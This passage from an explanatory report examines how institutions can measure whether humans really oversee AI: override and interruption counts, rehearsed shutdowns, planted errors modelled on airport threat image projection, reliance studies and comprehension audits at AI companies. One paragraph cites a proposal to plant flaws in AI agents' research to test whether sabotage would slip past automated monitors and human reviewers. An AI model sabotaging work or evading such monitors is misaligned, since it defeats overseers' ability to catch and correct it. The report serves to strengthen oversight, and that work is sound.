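Appeals give only a partial answer. Cigna expected about 5% of people to appeal a PXDX denial, which would mean 15,000 appeals from 300,000 denials. ProPublica later reported that a letter from a member of Congress cited an overturn rate of about 80% for a different type of Cigna denial. If that rate applied here, 12,000 appeals would have succeeded, but the 285,000 denials that no one appealed would remain unexamined. Those might well contain a smaller share of errors, since people with strong cases are presumably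 more likely to appeal.

Cigna was already recording how quickly its doctors cleared PXDX cases, the figure that exposed the problem, and sent them a monthly scorecard of the results. In other parts of the business, dashboards set a handling time of four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance, according to a ProPublica story republished by PNHP, a group of doctors who campaign for public health insurance. Managers threatened to dismiss a reviewer who worked more slowly. Managers can use the same log to protect careful review or to punish it, depending on whether they worry about the fastest reviewers or the slowest.

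### Fewer approvals and more interruptions at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that two of the ways people intervene when supervising AI agents moved in opposite directions. The study covers Claude Code in the months before auto mode, when it still asked permission for each action by default but users could switch on full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

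Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users, so the evidence above may not mean that experience makes people careless. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.) Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action in advance and have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something looks wrong. This fits the later finding that users approved nearly all permission prompts, since they may not rely on approvals to exercise control.

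The rise in interruptions does not prove that supervision has improved either. When Claude classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions, it found that users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. In another 17%, they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they already had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input from them.

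Longer turns could also raise the interruption rate per turn. Suppose a beginner interrupts 5 turns in 100 and each turn contains 10 actions, while an expert interrupts 9 in 100 and each contains 30. The expert interrupts more often per turn, but only 3 times per 1,000 actions, compared with the beginner's 5. Anthropic does not report the rate per action, so its figures don't show whether beginners or experts watch more closely.

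A third count, of interventions by Anthropic's own staff, fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the staff's most difficult tasks doubled. The simplest reading is that Claude needed less help, but interventions would also have fallen if staff had stopped noticing mistakes in ordinary work. The success rate can't rule this out, because it covers only the hardest tasks, while the interventions cover all sessions, and Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

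Anthropic also counted how often Claude stopped to ask a question. On complex tasks, Claude did this more often than people interrupted it. These stops belong in a log of escalations, but in a separate column, because they depend on the system recognising that it is unsure. A supervisor who steps in only when asked would miss errors that Claude makes with confidence.

Anthropic concludes that rules should focus on whether people are in a position to intervene when it matters, rather than require a person to approve every action. The study acknowledges that this is easier in software than in most work, because a programmer can run the code to see whether it works. A benefits reviewer has no such test, so if she steps in only when something looks wrong, errors may go unnoticed for a long time.

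### Testing the power to stop a system

Overrides happen often enough for a count to be useful, but vetoes are too rare. Suppose a well-run office would have good reason to suspend its AI once every three years on average, and that these occasions arise at random. The chance of a year without one is then e^(−1/3), or 72%. An office whose officials would never dare to suspend the system would also report zero suspensions, so a single year without one is very weak evidence about which kind of office this is. The well-run office's chance of having no suspensions falls to 5% only after nine years.

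Requests to suspend an AI system are more informative than vetoes. A veto count of zero may mean that nobody saw a reason to suspend the system, or that staff proposed it nine times and managers refused each time. In the second case, the refusals show the institution who can stop the system. The institution should log these requests with the reasons for refusal and what happened afterwards.

Many firms in oil, construction and nuclear energy make the power to intervene visible in ordinary work by giving every worker stop-work authority, the right to halt a job that seems unsafe without asking permission first. The employer promises not to punish anyone who stops a job in good faith and turns out to be wrong. These small stops happen much more often than full shutdowns. An office using AI could let any reviewer pause a batch of decisions until a named person has looked at it, then record how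 quickly the pause took effect, who lifted it, and how the reviewer fared at the next appraisal. If nobody has paused anything for a year, a manager could ask staff privately whether they believe the promise not to punish them.

Rehearsed shutdowns test whether the institution can manage without the system. On an ordinary day, the official who holds the veto orders the AI off, and staff decide cases by hand. The benefits office handles about 500 claims each working day. If its staff can decide only 200 a day without the AI, a two-day rehearsal leaves 600 claims waiting. If the office can then handle 50 extra claims a day, it clears the backlog in 12 working days. The office would learn how quickly the AI stops, whether staff still know how to work without it, and how much disruption a veto causes. An official who knows this in advance may be more willing to use the veto than one who has to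 guess during a crisis.

Neither rehearsals nor stop-work records fully show whether people can and will stop the system. A rehearsal shows that they can, but it doesn't test whether they would do so at risk to their careers. Stop-work records show whether people are willing to act on small matters, but those people may still give way when a halt would delay a major release or embarrass a minister.

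### Breaking the counts down

Counting overrides separately for each reviewer can reveal who has stopped disagreeing, but only if reviewers normally disagree often enough to measure. Suppose the benefits office has 20 reviewers who each handle 500 randomly assigned claims a month. In year one they average about 17 overrides each, so a reviewer with none stands out in a single month's data. By year two the average is 2, and about one careful reviewer in seven would have none in a given month by chance. The manager would need several months of data to identify a reviewer who may have stopped disagreeing, and should then read some of that reviewer's cases instead of setting an override quota.

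The benefits office should also divide overrides by what is at stake and by their direction. ICE's record shows why direction matters. The office could separate overrides that turn a refusal into a payment from those that turn a payment into a refusal. Attention may also be lowest where the work is hardest to supervise. Among agents built by Anthropic's customers, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper estimates, because the method sometimes found human involvement where there was none.

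The burden of disagreeing is harder to see in a log, but an office can measure part of it. ICE officers had to write a justification when they overrode the tool, and agreeing was easier. The benefits office could require one written sentence for every decision in a random half of its claims, and only for overrides in the other half. If reviewers override more often when both choices need a sentence, the paperwork has been discouraging disagreement, and specialists can check whether the additional overrides were right.

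Paperwork is only one deterrent to overriding the AI, and requiring everyone to write a sentence won't remove the fear of a manager. The office could track how often supervisors reverse overrides, as Hausman did, and how often those reversals turn out to be wrong. It could also compare reviewers on temporary contracts with permanent staff who handle similar claims. If the temporary staff record as many doubts before seeing the AI's answer but override it less often, they are probably noticing the same problems and keeping quiet about them.

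## The view that reviewers should be tested with planted errors

Supporters of testing argue that only cases with known answers can distinguish justified trust from inattention, because the two can look the same in a log of accepted recommendations. They would plant known errors among the real cases and count how many the reviewers catch. A reviewer whose trust is justified should still catch many of them, while one who has stopped reading will approve nearly all of them.

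In year two, the benefits office's reviewers correctly overrode 20 recommendations a month, but the manager did not know how many errors they had missed. Testing them with planted errors would allow an estimate. Suppose they caught 20% of the planted errors and the same share of real ones. Their 20 correct overrides would then be a fifth of the AI's errors, so the AI would have made about 100 errors a month and reviewers would have missed about 80. Specialists would have to confirm which overrides were correct, but they would not have to decide a large sample of claims from scratch.

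This estimate is reliable only if planted errors are as hard to catch as real ones. If reviewers caught 40% of the planted errors but only 20% of the real ones, the office would conclude that the AI had made 50 errors and that 30 had got through, when it had actually made 100 and 80 had got through. Airports have the most experience with this problem.

### False weapons at airport checkpoints

Airport baggage screeners almost never see a real bomb, and people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. Many airports therefore use threat image projection (TIP), which adds X-ray images of weapons to the X-rays of passengers' bags. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests, which 728 screeners at a European airport took over four years.

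The airport had a library of about 1,000 threat images for each of its two types of X-ray machine. The images showed bombs, guns, knives and other items, each from four angles. While a screener worked, the system picked an image and merged it into the X-ray of a real bag at a random position. It did this to 2.9% of bags. The screener knew that the system was monitoring her, but not which bags it had altered.

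If a screener suspected a threat, she pressed a button, and the system immediately showed whether it had inserted a false image. If it had, she examined the bag again without the image; otherwise, staff searched the bag by hand or tested it for explosives. The system recorded each false image as a hit or a miss under her user ID, and her score was the percentage she caught. EU rules require more training for screeners who score below a set threshold.

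The airport also sent people through the checkpoint with real prohibited items, and Buser and colleagues compared the screeners' TIP scores with the results of about 1,200 of these covert tests. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on TIP had almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item. Compared with the average detection rate of 79%, that would mean finding about 85% of the items. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues had found a moderate correlation in one dataset and none in another, so Buser and colleagues' larger study strengthens the case that TIP measures a real skill.

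However, screeners caught a larger share of the false images than of the real items. A TIP score is therefore better for comparing screeners, or following them over time, than for predicting how many weapons they would find. An office that plants errors should likewise trust the trend in its detection rate more than the level. If its planted errors are easier to catch than real ones, it will underestimate how many real errors its reviewers miss.

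Scoring individual screeners reliably requires a lot of data. Buser and colleagues calculated the scores' reliability, which is the share of the variation between screeners that reflects real differences rather than chance. The usual minimum is 0.7 for a first impression and 0.8 if the score has consequences for the person. In the first half-year, 93 images per screener were enough to reach 0.7. By the eighth, it took 189, because scores had risen and screeners differed less from one another. Reaching 0.8 took 214 images on average. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether scores rose because the screeners became more skilled or because they grew familiar with the images.

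### The ability to spot errors and the readiness to object

A reviewer who rejects every recommendation will catch every planted error, so the detection rate is not enough by itself. Signal detection theory separately measures how well a reviewer can tell wrong recommendations from right ones and how readily she objects.

Suppose each claim leaves the reviewer with some degree of doubt about the AI's recommendation. Wrong recommendations raise more doubt on average, but some wrong ones look fine and some right ones look odd. She objects when her doubt passes a threshold. Her sensitivity, d′, is the difference between her average doubt for wrong recommendations and her average doubt for right ones, measured in standard deviations. Her criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. The higher it is, the more reluctant she is to object.

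Let H be the detection rate and F the share of right recommendations that she rejects. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then:

- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

| Benefits office | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, H | 60% | 20% |
| Right recommendations rejected, F | 1% | 0.2% |
| z(H) | 0.25 | −0.84 |
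| z(F) | −2.33 | −2.88 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.58 | 2.04 |
| Criterion, c | 1.04 | 1.86 |

The higher criterion in year two means reviewers needed more doubt before they objected. The lower sensitivity means they had also got worse at telling wrong recommendations from right ones, perhaps because they no longer opened the files. If they had kept their year-one sensitivity and only become more reluctant to object, rejecting 0.2% of right recommendations, they would have caught 38% of the errors. Reluctance therefore accounts for about 22 points of the 40-point fall in the detection rate, and lost ability for the other 18.

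Some of that reluctance was sensible, because errors had become rarer. Suppose all errors are equally serious and a team with year-one sensitivity chose the threshold that produced the fewest final errors in year two. It would catch only 31 of the 100 errors and make 11 false overrides, leaving 80 final errors. A fall in the detection rate from 60% to 31% would therefore not be alarming, but the rarity of errors does not justify the fall in sensitivity.

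The two problems also need different remedies. When the AI got worse in year three, the manager could have told reviewers to object more readily, but at their reduced sensitivity, even the best threshold would have lowered the final errors only from 339 to about 330. If the reviewers had also regained their year-one sensitivity, the best threshold would have lowered the errors to about 247.

These formulas assume that doubts about right and wrong recommendations follow bell curves of equal width. Reluctance could explain the whole decline only if doubts about right recommendations varied about twice as much as doubts about wrong ones. That is possible, but the office would need evidence for it.

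Planted errors supply only H, so the benefits office also needs F. The airport could not provide F because its system recorded only the total number of other bags that screeners had rejected, and many of those contained oversized bottles or laptops that passengers should have taken out. The benefits office could estimate F by having specialists re-examine the 40 overrides a month.

### Knowing when to follow the AI

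Researchers who study how people use AI advice speak of "appropriate reliance", which means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measure it by having people decide a case alone, see the AI's advice, and then decide again. Without the first decision, no one can tell whether a person followed the AI or simply agreed with it. The two measures use only cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first:

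- Relative AI reliance = cases where the person was wrong, the AI was right and the person switched ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right
- Relative self-reliance = cases where the person was right, the AI was wrong and the person did not switch ÷ all cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong

Suppose a reviewer decides 100 claims and initially disagrees with the AI on 17. She is wrong on 12 of these and switches to the AI's answer on 3 of the 12, so her relative AI reliance is 25%. She is right on the other 5 and keeps her answer on 4, so her relative self-reliance is 80%. She ends up with 9 + 1 = 10 errors among the 17 claims, whereas always following the AI would have produced 5.

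People can score high on self-reliance just because they rarely change their answers. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them. When participants who saw the advice without explanations disagreed with the AI, they switched to right advice 29.6% of the time (relative AI reliance) and rejected wrong advice 71.9% of the time (relative self-reliance). They therefore switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice. The researchers took the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but someone who switched at random in 29% of disagreements would have scored about the same on both measures.

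Adding the two measures together is therefore helpful. A total of 100% means people switched equally often to right and wrong advice, and a higher total suggests some ability to tell them apart. When the AI highlighted the words behind its judgement, the total rose from 101% to 108%, mostly because people followed right advice more often.

A study of doctors shows the same problem. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to classify 24 sets of skin images as benign or malignant, before and after seeing AI advice. When the dermatologists were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer in 139 of 1,384 cases (10.0%). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they switched in 82 of 569 cases (14.4%).

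The total is 95.6%, so the dermatologists switched to wrong advice slightly more readily than to right advice. They still gained a net 57 correct decisions (139 − 82), about 1% of all their decisions, because the AI was right in most of the disagreements. The two groups of cases may have differed in difficulty, so the figures do not prove that the dermatologists preferred bad advice, but they do show that a self-reliance score of 86% is poor evidence of good judgement.

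Relative self-reliance also leaves out cases that the reviewer would have got wrong alone, so it can hide a loss of skill. Suppose that in year one the reviewers' first answers were right in 300 of the 400 cases the AI got wrong, and they kept those right answers 80% of the time. They would catch 240 errors. If in year three their first answers were right in only 100 of the 400 cases, and they still kept those right answers 80% of the time, they would catch 80. Their relative self-reliance would be 80% in both years, although their detection rate had fallen from 60% to 20%. The office should therefore also track how often reviewers are right before they see the AI's answer. By contrast, relative self-reliance would be only 30% among the reviewers who feared their manager.

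Asking people how much they trust the AI can't replace these tests. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. Explanations don't reliably solve this problem. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which people overrode wrong advice 40% of the time without explanations and 38% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance, so people may have followed the AI more whether or not it was right.

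Most of this research studies people with no professional experience of the task. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 had used novices. They also found no agreement on how to measure appropriate reliance.

Banks are only beginning to work on the problem. In *Another potential AI problem*, published in *American Banker*, Crosman (2026) reports that bank leaders are starting to worry about staff who miss the mistakes of an AI that is usually right. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia has begun research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on how its employees can avoid relying on AI too much or too little (CBA, 2025).

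### How many planted errors an office needs

Experiments often include too few wrong recommendations to support firm conclusions. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested people on a task similar to an identity check in a public office. They agreed with correct advice more often when they saw it from the start than when it came after their own first decision. The difference for incorrect advice was not statistically significant, possibly because there were so few cases of it.

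An office that plants only a few dozen errors gets an imprecise estimate of how many errors its reviewers catch. If they catch 18 of 30 planted errors, the detection rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 75%, so the manager could not tell whether the reviewers catch most errors or fewer than half.

Detecting a change is even harder, because both measurements are uncertain. The usual standard is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the detection rate really has fallen by a given amount. The number of planted errors required depends heavily on the size of the fall.

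| Fall in the detection rate | Planted errors needed in each period |
|---|---|
| From 60% to 50% | about 388 |
| From 60% to 40% | about 97 |
| From 60% to 20% | about 23 |

The benefits office could therefore have detected the collapse in year two with very few planted errors, but detecting a slow decline would have taken many more. Planting 97 a month would add about 1% to the caseload. Each of the 20 reviewers decides about 25 claims a day, so the extra work would take one reviewer about four days a month. These numbers also hold only if the planted errors are varied. If most of them repeat the same mistake, the office will learn mainly whether its reviewers notice that mistake.

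Testing on this scale would also change what the office is measuring. In year two the AI made only 100 real errors a month, so adding 97 planted ones would almost double the number that reviewers saw. Reviewers might become more alert, which is one of the reasons airports use TIP. That would be good for claimants, but the detection rate would then be the rate for reviewers who are regularly tested, and it might fall if the tests stopped.

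Large decisions are too rare for this kind of statistics. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose two tests for companies whose AI agents do much of their research. One would plant flaws in the agents' work, partly to see whether sabotage would get past the automated monitors and human reviewers. The other would give managers deliberately flawed proposals on matters reserved for people, such as whether to release a model. Suppose a company could plant two such proposals a year and its managers rejected one. The 95% interval for their detection rate would run from about 9% to 91%. The company might learn more by asking the managers why they approved the other proposal.

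### Objections to planted errors

One objection is that planted cases may not resemble real ones. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) reports that 51 screeners rated 600 TIP images from their own airport and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images that placed a weapon among loose items in a tray but only 8% for those that placed it in a bag, so better design can remove much of the problem.

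The benefits office could plant its AI's past mistakes with the names and details changed. The test would be too easy if it used only mistakes that reviewers had caught, so it should include some that were found on appeal or when specialists decided claims again. Past mistakes will not cover new kinds of failure, but the office can anticipate some of those. Before the benefit rules changed in year three, it could have planted recommendations that wrongly applied the old rules, to see whether reviewers would notice.

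Staff may also learn to recognise the tests. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year, which may not have been enough. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace more of the easy images when average scores approach 90%. An office could plant both new and previously used cases. If reviewers start catching more of the used cases but not more of the new ones, they are probably recognising the used cases.

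Instant feedback may also lead screeners who meet threats only through TIP to assume that a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no false image. Similarly, a benefits reviewer might drop her suspicion of a claim once she learns it is not a test, so the office should withhold feedback until she has finished with it. Airports can also counter the assumption with covert tests, which use real objects and give no such signal.

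A more serious danger is that a planted error might lead to a real decision. The dangerous commands in Anthropic's trial could not run. The benefits office could get similar protection by building its tests from closed claims under invented names and having the software withdraw each one after the reviewer's decision. It could count the test claims each day to confirm that all had been withdrawn. The office would also have to keep the test claims out of its official statistics and any data used to retrain the AI.

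Finally, reviewers may resent being tricked by their employer. It should help if the office tells them that it plants errors, without telling them which claims are tests. The screeners in the airport study knew that TIP was monitoring them, and Pistillo and colleagues point out that US clinical laboratories must process test samples with undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples. However, people may be more careful when they suspect a test, so the results will probably overstate how well they usually review.

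Reviewers would be right to resent the tests if managers punished them for bad luck. With 97 planted errors a month, each of the 20 reviewers would see about five. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors on average has about a 9% chance of catching at most one of the five. In a team of 20 equally good reviewers, one or two would therefore look negligent in a typical month. If the office needed as many cases per person as the airport did to reach a reliability of 0.8, it would have to wait about three and a half years before judging individuals. Until then, it should use the results to assess the team and its working conditions.

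## The view that understanding should be examined

A benefits reviewer who misses a planted error may have been in a hurry, or she may no longer know the rules well enough to recognise the mistake. Her manager could find out which by asking her to decide a similar claim and explain her decision, with plenty of time and no AI recommendation. She may need a lighter caseload if she gets it right, but extra time won't help if she gets it wrong.

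Some people want everyone who approves AI-assisted work to be examined in this way, because they think an approval means little if the person giving it doesn't understand the work. People used to gain much of this understanding by doing the work themselves. Spinellis points out in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that programmers who didn't understand a piece of code could not usefully change it, so their ignorance was hard to hide. But a programmer who reviews an AI's change can approve it without understanding it, as long as it passes the automated tests.

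*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) criticises rules such as the AI Act for requiring a human overseer without specifying how competent that person must be. This is a little harsh, since Article 14 does require that overseers be able to understand the system. But the article doesn't require anyone to test whether they do.

### A minimum level of understanding

A person can supervise a system without understanding everything about it. *Position* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2026) proposes a minimum level of understanding called the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. Below it, a person can still approve the AI's work but can no longer oversee it. The minimum consists of three abilities. In the benefits office, a reviewer would need to be able to spot evidence that contradicts a recommendation (verification), work out a claimant's entitlement without the AI's summary (reconstruction),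 and recognise when a claim should go to someone senior because evidence is missing (boundary awareness). A reviewer who is bad at one of these can't make up for it by being good at the others.

This is a lower standard than doing the whole job by hand. A software developer may forget the exact syntax of a programming language, as long as she can explain what a program assumes and how it could fail. A doctor might have to list the possible diagnoses for a case, or find errors that an examiner has inserted into a patient's chart. Lin and colleagues want people to do these checks without AI help, because they will need the same abilities when the AI is wrong or unavailable.

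If people's understanding falls below the minimum, the institution can redesign the system so that they do more of the reasoning, add a second reviewer, or give the responsibility to someone who can exercise it. Otherwise, it would be holding people accountable for decisions they could not judge.

Lin and colleagues also argue that oversight tends to collapse suddenly, because the AI makes up for gaps in people's understanding until an unusual case exposes them. But oversight can fail suddenly even when understanding declines gradually. The benefits reviewers' skill could have declined slightly every month, and errors would still have jumped when the AI got worse in year three. Lin and colleagues offer no measurements that locate a threshold, so an institution would have to choose its own pass mark. It could compare reviewers' test scores with the share of planted errors the team catches,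 and set the mark above the scores at which reviewers tend to miss most of them.

### Testing people on their own work

Good work used to be reasonable evidence that its author understood it, but AI assistance weakens it. In an experiment reported in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, 2026), students who used ChatGPT wrote better code but remembered less of it.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a website for a game similar to tic-tac-toe. Some used an AI agent that edited their code directly, while others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. Each student then answered 12 questions about their own code, such as what a particular function was for. Students with the agent built better websites but scored much lower on the questions. Once the researchers accounted for each student's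 background and AI tool, website quality barely helped predict the score, raising the share of variation explained from 40% to 42%.

An AI model wrote these questions from each student's code, so an institution could produce similar tests cheaply, but it would have to check that people couldn't guess the answers. Balepur and colleagues gave some trial questions to two students who had never seen the code. The students scored 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

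People's ratings of their own understanding are only partly reliable. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, asked 35 students, academics and developers to write one short program alone and another with an AI chatbot. The researchers then inserted four errors into each program. Participants found 88.5% of the errors in the code they had written alone and 80% in the code they had produced with AI. Yet 18 of the 33 who rated their understanding gave both programs the same rating. But people who rated their understanding one point higher on a five-point scale did find errors about 20% faster.

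This kind of test partly measures memory. Participants said they had found 59% of the errors in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the AI-assisted code. An institution that wants to test reasoning should therefore also ask for explanations. The research newsletter RDEL's *How does AI-assisted coding impact code comprehension?* describes a study in which AI users did significantly worse on open questions, such as why they had written code a certain way, but not on closed questions about where the code did something.

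### How a comprehension audit would work

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) turns this idea into a detailed procedure for companies that develop the most advanced AI models. Three of these companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. A comprehension audit is an independent examination of whether the people responsible for AI-assisted work understand it. It can stop a release, unlike the checks that Lin and colleagues describe.

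The auditors would be technical experts, preferably from outside the company, who spend months inside it following its work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out four levels of assurance for outside audits of AI companies, and the second would already give auditors the access they need. Those audits would include interviews with staff about how the company works, but would not test whether staff understand what they have built.

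The auditors first select a contribution, a meaningful piece of research or development such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. A contribution may include hundreds of code changes. They choose some at random and others because of warning signs, such as a team that produces three times as much code while its reviewers comment less. They then study the code, results and decision records without telling the team.

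The auditors then call a meeting at short notice, so that the team has little time to learn what it should already know. The meeting resembles the oral defence of a doctoral thesis and might last up to 90 minutes. The auditors ask team members to explain what the contribution does, why they designed it that way and how it could fail, and they follow up on weak answers. Team members may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions. They must say if they learned something only after finishing the work.

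Bodkin and colleagues require different depths of understanding for different subjects, because nobody can fully explain how a modern AI model reaches its outputs.

| Required depth | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the code behaves, and how the team made its decisions |
| Familiarity | Main findings and analysis of results |
| Limited understanding | The model's inner workings and the root causes of its behaviour |

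Each important aspect of a project must have at least one team member who can answer questions about it. This rule is practical for large projects, but the team may still not understand the whole. The definition of collective understanding in *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) also requires that members can combine their expertise and examine disagreements. An auditor could test this by asking two specialists how a change in one's part of the project would affect the other's.

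The team can pass, pass conditionally or fail. It passes conditionally if the gaps are in less important areas or if knowledge was lost because someone recently left, and it must fix these problems by a deadline. If the team fails, it must stop developing the contribution, and the company must pause the release of any system that depends on it, even for internal use. The pause ends when the auditors verify that the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, a department can lose its right to release anything and be forced to withdraw earlier releases. A team can appeal to a review board, but the pause stays in force during the appeal.

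Bodkin and colleagues give two invented examples to show how much understanding they would require. One describes a team that would fail. The team has built software that tests many versions of a model and automatically promotes the best. The team leader explains the design well and says that the software excludes any test run that stops early. In fact, the code fills in the missing scores with typical values, so an unfinished run could win, and nobody on the team knows whether this has happened.

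In the other example, an engineer repeated a test after an odd result and reported only the second run. She can list the possible causes and admits that she can't justify excluding the first run. Her team passes, with a recommendation to be more rigorous, because the audit tests for ignorance rather than poor judgement. That keeps the measure clear, but it also lets a team pass with a wrong conclusion.

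### How many audits are enough

The auditors cannot examine everything, so they need to know how many contributions to sample. Let p be the share of contributions whose teams would fail an audit. If the auditors choose one at random, the chance that it passes is 1 − p. The chance that n of them all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one failure is

D = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Solving for n gives

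n = ln(1 − D) / ln(1 − p)

If 10% of contributions would fail an audit, auditors need 22 audits for a 90% chance of finding at least one failure, because ln(0.1) / ln(0.9) = 21.9.

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

These audits can show that failures exist, but they are a poor measure of the failure rate. If only 1% of a company's contributions would fail, 22 audits would still have a 20% chance of finding at least one failure. A single failure should therefore lead to more audits before anyone concludes that understanding has collapsed across the company.

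The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they miss 30% of failures, a true failure rate of 10% looks like 7%, and they need 32 audits for a 90% chance of finding a failure. The result also depends on how they choose the sample. Suppose all the failures come from one of ten equal-sized teams. A random sample of 22 contributions has a 90% chance of including that team's work. If the auditors save time by choosing two teams at random and examining 11 contributions from each, the chance falls to 20%.

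The calculation is different for small institutions. If 2 of the benefits office's 20 reviewers no longer understood the rules, the manager would have to test 14 of them for a 90% chance of finding at least one of the two, so testing all 20 would be simpler.

### Fewer comments on code in open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues also looked for signs that people already pay less attention to each other's code. They studied 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI, comparing the first three months of 2024 with the period from October 2025 to June 2026. The data included 54,000 to 162,000 accepted changes per quarter.

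They identified AI use from traces such as a coding tool's signature or an AI agent's account. By the last quarter, they found such traces in 17% of proposed changes. Many tools leave no trace, so some of the other changes must also contain AI-written code.

They measured coverage, the share of accepted changes that at least one person other than the author had formally reviewed. They also measured how many comments human reviewers left on particular lines, per thousand changed lines, in the changes they reviewed. To treat recent and older changes equally, they counted only what happened within eight weeks of a change being proposed. They separately analysed 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 changes in a quarter.

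| | January–March 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes reviewed by a person | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Comments per 1,000 changed lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Average lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

The rate of comments had fallen to 46% of its early-2024 level for changes without detected AI use and to 36% for those with it. Both percentages are relative to the same early-2024 rate, because the researchers detected no AI use in that period. Coverage for changes without detected AI use stayed near 80%. Like the benefits office's review completion rate, coverage doesn't depend on how carefully anyone reviewed the work, so it could look healthy while comments became scarcer. It also doesn't account for the size of the change.

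The last two rows of the table, calculated from the study's totals, show that the larger size of changes explains much of the decline. If reviewers had made as many comments per change as in 2024, the number of comments per thousand lines would still have fallen to 61% of its old level for changes without detected AI use and to 47% for changes with it. Reviewers also made about a quarter fewer comments per change in both groups.

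The growth in size is still concerning because, as Osmani points out in *Agentic Code Review*, AI agents produce code much faster but people read no faster than before. However, the study counted automatically generated files, which may need little comment.

Treating the 42 busiest accounts separately also affects the coverage figure. People reviewed only 20% of these accounts' changes in June 2026, and with them included, total coverage falls from 76% in early 2024 to 68% that month. But this fall seems to come from changes in which repositories were active. In the 332 repositories active in every quarter studied, total coverage was 76% in early 2024 and 78% in June 2026. Comments per thousand lines still fell in these repositories, to 52% of their old level without detected AI use and 36% with it.

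Neither measure proves that people understand less. One reviewer may read a change carefully and have nothing to add, while another may leave ten comments about spelling. AI reviewers may also have taken over some routine comments, which would reduce the human count without any loss of understanding. Bodkin and colleagues therefore treat these figures as clues about where to audit. They suggest checking later whether teams with few comments do worse in audits.

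### Exams for reactor operators and pilots

Some industries have long tested whether people can work without the automation they normally use. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses everyone who operates a reactor's controls. Candidates must pass a written exam and a practical test that includes emergencies in a control room simulator. Once licensed, they take a practical test every year and a written exam at least every two years. They must also work a minimum number of shifts each quarter, and those who fall short need 40 hours of supervised work before they can operate the controls again.

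Airline pilots face similar tests. The autopilot does much of the flying on an ordinary flight, but the standard proficiency check for US airline pilots requires them to fly an instrument approach by hand with a simulated engine failure. A simulator lets examiners test how pilots handle a rare emergency without endangering anyone.

These exams test general competence, while a comprehension audit tests whether people understand one particular piece of work. An engineer might know a great deal about training AI models and still not know what her agents built last week. A reactor operator who fails her exam has to stop working at the controls until she has retrained, whereas a failed comprehension audit stops the release.

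Bodkin and colleagues note that nuclear licensing covers engineered systems whose principles are well understood, unlike those of advanced AI. The benefits office is closer to the reactor, because the benefit rules are written down and specialists can usually agree on the right answer. The office could have each reviewer decide ten closed claims without the AI and explain two of the decisions. If the 20 reviewers can handle 200 claims a day by hand, the test would take each of them one day. Testing everyone twice a year would take about 40 working days in total, or less than 1% of the team's time. The office could also borrow the rule about minimum shifts by having every reviewer decide some real claims by hand each quarter.

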